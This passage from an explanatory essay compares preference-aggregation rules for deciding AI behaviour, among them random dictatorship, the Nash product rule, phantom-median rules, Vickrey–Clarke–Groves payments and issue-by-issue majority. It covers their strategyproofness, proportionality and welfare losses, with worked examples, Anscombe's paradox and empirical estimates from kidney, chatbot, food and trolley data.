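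The rule's inefficiency is mild in the five-person example. Giving honesty 70% and privacy 30% would benefit person 1 by ten percentage points and hurt nobody. But persons 4 and 5 make up 40% of the group, and only 30% of the training would then go to anything either of them approves, so removing the inefficiency this way would sacrifice some fairness.

In larger groups, the rule can leave everyone worse off than necessary. Suppose 16 of 20 people approve honesty and the other four approve privacy. Each of those four also approves a different extra principle, which a different four of the 16 approve too. Each extra principle has five supporters and privacy has only four, so the rule gives 80% to honesty, 5% to each extra principle and nothing to privacy. Each of the 16 then sees 85% go to principles they approve, and each of the four sees 5%. Giving 90% to honesty and 10% to privacy would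 raise those shares to 90% and 10%.

All 20 could arrange this by agreeing that 18 of them will tick only honesty and two will tick only privacy. So groups can gain by misreporting under this rule, although individuals cannot. In their study of incentive ratios, Aziz and colleagues cite a limit on the waste. No other division can multiply everyone's benefit by more than a constant times the cube root of the number of people. For 1,000 people the cube root is 10, so the limit still allows a large loss.

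Designers who put fairness and efficiency first might settle for a weaker safeguard, under which an extra approval never reduces a principle's share. Brandl and colleagues describe an efficient and fair rule with this property, which the Nash product rule lacks. Even with this safeguard, Aziz and colleagues prove that misreporting under that rule can, in the worst case, multiply a person's benefit by a factor that grows linearly with the number of participants. The factor is at most two under the Nash product rule. The average gain in their simulations was far smaller.

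### Dividing whole units

Some things come only in whole units, such as places in a constitution that a developer wants to divide between themes. *Discrete Budget Aggregation* (Schmidt-Kraepelin, Suksompong and Utke, 2025) studies how to divide such units when each participant says how many every theme should get and prefers results with a smaller total difference from that request.

If requests must also be in whole units, some strategyproof rules are not dictatorships. They build on the phantom voters used with medians. For each theme, the rule takes the median of people's requests and a set of phantom requests, which start at zero and rise step by step until the medians add up to the number of units available. Some of these rules are also proportional, but only in a limited sense. When each person wants all the units to go to one theme of their choice, each theme gets a share of the units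 equal to its share of supporters, rounded up or down to a whole unit.

With other requests, a rule of this kind can give units to a theme that nobody wanted. If two people divide four units between three themes, and one asks for 4, 0 and 0 while the other asks for 3, 1 and 0, the rule returns 2, 1 and 1. The rule can also favour one person over another. Suppose two people divide two units between four themes, and one wants a unit each for the first two while the other wants a unit each for the last two. The rule may satisfy one person completely and give the other nothing, because it treats each theme separately and ignores which requests came from the same person.

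Schmidt-Kraepelin and colleagues prove that no strategyproof rule that treats all participants alike can rule out such failures. Every such rule sometimes violates a modest standard called justified representation. The standard applies to any group that is large enough to deserve one unit and whose members all want at least one unit for the same theme. It requires that at least one member gets a unit for some theme they asked for. A computer found the proof, which covers 45 profiles.

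They give a much shorter argument for a stricter standard of proportionality. Three people divide three places between four themes. Each wants one place for safety. The first wants the other two for education, the second for health and the third for the arts. If the rule keeps the number of places for each theme between the lowest and highest requests, safety gets exactly one. The other two places cannot cover three themes, so someone's theme gets nothing.

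Suppose that theme is education. Its supporter can ask for all three places to go to education, leaving out safety. The stricter standard then requires at least one place for education, because this person makes up a third of the group and would otherwise get nothing they asked for. It also requires at least one for safety, because the other two people both want it. The supporter gets both safety and education, which is closer to their real request. As before, a person gains by leaving others to support a popular theme.

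A more expressive ballot narrows the choice of strategyproof rules. If people may request fractions, such as 1.5 places, but the result must be in whole units, the only strategyproof rules that can produce every possible division are dictatorships (apart from the trivial case of one unit and two themes). An organiser could round every request to whole units before using a phantom rule. With four themes, a lie could then reduce a person's total difference from the result by at most four units, which is a lot when there are three places to divide but very little when there are 1,000.

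### Strength of feeling

Strategyproof rules often discard information about how much people care. Suppose ten people decide whether an AI should give short or detailed answers about medicines. Seven slightly prefer short answers and would each benefit by 1 from them. Three manage serious illnesses and would each benefit by 10 from detailed answers. The total benefit is 7 with short answers and 30 with detailed ones.

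A majority vote chooses short answers. Random dictatorship chooses detailed answers 30% of the time, for an average total of 13.9, which is better than the majority vote but less than half of what detailed answers would deliver. Adding up reported benefits would lead to detailed answers if everyone were honest, but people could gain by exaggerating, as in the earlier example with three people.

The same dilemma exists in reward learning. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that pooled comparisons reflect strength of preference when labelers' choices are partly random. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone with a mild preference might pick their preferred response 60% of the time, and someone with a strong preference 95% of the time, which gives the second person more effect on the trained model. But labelers can increase their own effect by choosing as though they felt more strongly, and exaggerating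 further always increases it more. If everyone always picks their preferred response, the comparisons no longer reflect strength of preference.

Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments can keep this information and still make honesty each person's best strategy, but they are vulnerable to groups that misreport together. In the earlier example, a detailed answer was worth $5 to one person and did $1 of harm to each of two others. One opponent who falsely claimed a harm of $10 had to pay $4. If both opponents claim $10, they block the answer and neither pays anything, because either claim alone would have blocked it.

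Ignoring strength of feeling can also be a deliberate choice. Nobody can directly compare one person's moral distress with another's, and equal votes at least prevent people from gaining power by sounding more upset. But equal votes disadvantage people like the three patients, because their ballots can't show that their need really is stronger.

### Losing on most issues

A majority can even be unhappy with the result of a series of majority votes. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out in 1976 that most people may be on the losing side of most issues. Suppose five people vote on three requirements for an AI:

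| Person | Cite sources? | Ask follow-up questions? | Warn about risks? | Issues won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No | 1 of 3 |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | 1 of 3 |
| 3 | No | No | Yes | 1 of 3 |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | |

Three of the five people lose on two of the three issues. If they care equally about each issue, they would rather have no requirements. They can't express this preference on the ballot, because they vote on each requirement separately.

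These three voters can get a better outcome only by acting together. If all three vote "No" on everything, the AI has no requirements, and each of them gets their way on two issues instead of one. The same plan works under the rule that picks the most-approved options, if the ballot lists adopting and omitting each requirement as separate options, six in all, and three can win.

Random dictatorship would spread the results more evenly. On average, persons 1 to 3 would get their way on 1.4 issues, and persons 4 and 5 on 1.8. But the total number of satisfied judgments would fall from nine out of 15 to an average of 7.8.

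Anscombe's paradox can occur only when votes are fairly close on average. If more than half of the people lose on more than half of the issues, then more than a quarter of all judgments are on the losing side. The paradox therefore cannot occur if the winning side averages at least 75% of the vote. In the example, it averages 60%.

### Losses measured in four domains

Wojtowicz and colleagues used real choices to estimate how much welfare is lost under random dictatorship. Participants had chosen which of two patients should receive a kidney, which recipient should get donated food, which of two chatbot responses was better, or whom a self-driving car should spare in a trolley problem. The researchers fitted weights to each person's choices and calculated how various rules would affect everyone.

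They measured welfare as the improvement over deciding each case by coin toss, so a 26% loss means that random dictatorship delivers 74% of the best possible rule's improvement. The average majority in the table is calculated from the gap they report between the larger and smaller sides. The last column shows how well the fitted weights predicted choices left out of the fitting.

| Domain | Welfare lost under random dictatorship | Average majority | Choices predicted correctly |
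|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 83% | 87.8% |
| Chatbot responses | 26.0% | 80% | 74.5% |
| Food distribution | 31.0% | 76% | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 71% | 60.1% |

Random dictatorship had smaller drawbacks when people agreed more, because it overrides a majority less often when the minority is smaller. The average majority exceeded 75% in every domain except the trolley problems, so majority votes on these choices could have produced Anscombe's paradox only there.

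These losses are much smaller than the worst case, in which a strategyproof method may achieve as little as 1/*k* of the best possible welfare with *k* labelers. With 19 people in the food data and 2,387 in the chatbot data, 1/*k* would be about 5% and 0.04%, while random dictatorship achieved 69% and 74%. The percentages are not strictly comparable, because the 1/*k* bound doesn't measure welfare relative to a coin toss. The bound only limits what a method can guarantee for every possible set of preferences, and methods can do better on most sets. In these data the loss depended on how much people disagreed, and it was smaller for the larger group.

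Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the worst case for random dictatorship is even worse. If a few people care intensely about something and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite, random dictatorship may deliver almost none of the possible improvement. They found that this pattern did not generally arise in the four domains, and they describe the losses as limited. That description fits kidney allocation better than the trolley problems, where random dictatorship lost more than two-fifths of the possible improvement.

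The estimates also depend on the fitted weights, which for trolley problems predicted only 60% of choices. Noise in the weights could make people seem to disagree more than they do. The method also infers strength of feeling from consistency, so someone who always follows a mild preference appears to care a great deal.

The other rules in the comparison differ mainly in who loses out. Maximising total welfare loses no welfare by definition, but people can sway the result by exaggerating. Pooled training on comparisons would lose as much welfare as random dictatorship if labelers answered without random error and each contributed equally to every question. With the chatbot data, all three of these methods left some people worse off than a coin toss would have.

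A fourth method, which maximises total welfare subject to a floor for each person, kept everyone at or above that floor. Average welfare fell as the floor rose, and a small number of people accounted for most of the fall. The highest possible floor protects the worst-off person as much as possible, and Kleine Buening and colleagues showed that people can manipulate a rule that does this. Random dictatorship produced the most equal benefits when people's choices were highly consistent, as it did in the example of Anscombe's paradox.

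### How the main rules compare

In the table below, resistance to groups means the weak form described earlier. A rule that one person can manipulate fails this test automatically.

| Rule | Resists one person | Resists groups | Proportional | Sensitive to strength of feeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | No | No | No | No |
| Borda rule, which reward models approximate | No | No | No | Only through the order of options |
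| Mean of numerical answers | No | No | Yes, if answers are honest, though a minority may win less than its share of decisions based on the mean | No, but extreme answers move the result more |
| Median on a line | Yes, if preferences are single-peaked | Yes, on the same condition | No | No |
| Issue-by-issue majority | Yes, if preferences are separable | No | No | No |
| Most-approved options win | Yes, if people care only about how many approved options win | No | No | No |
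| Proportional approval voting | No | No | Yes | No |
| Random dictatorship | Yes | No | Yes, on average | No |
| Conditional utilitarian rule | Yes, if people care only about the total share of approved options | No | Yes | No |
| Nash product rule | Partly, since a lie can at most double a person's benefit | No | Yes | Only between options on one person's ballot, if the ballot allows it |
| Group-informed consensus | No | No | No, small groups can get a near-veto | No |
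| Highest total of reported benefits | No | No | No | Yes |
| Highest total, with Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments | Yes | No | No | Yes, measured in money |
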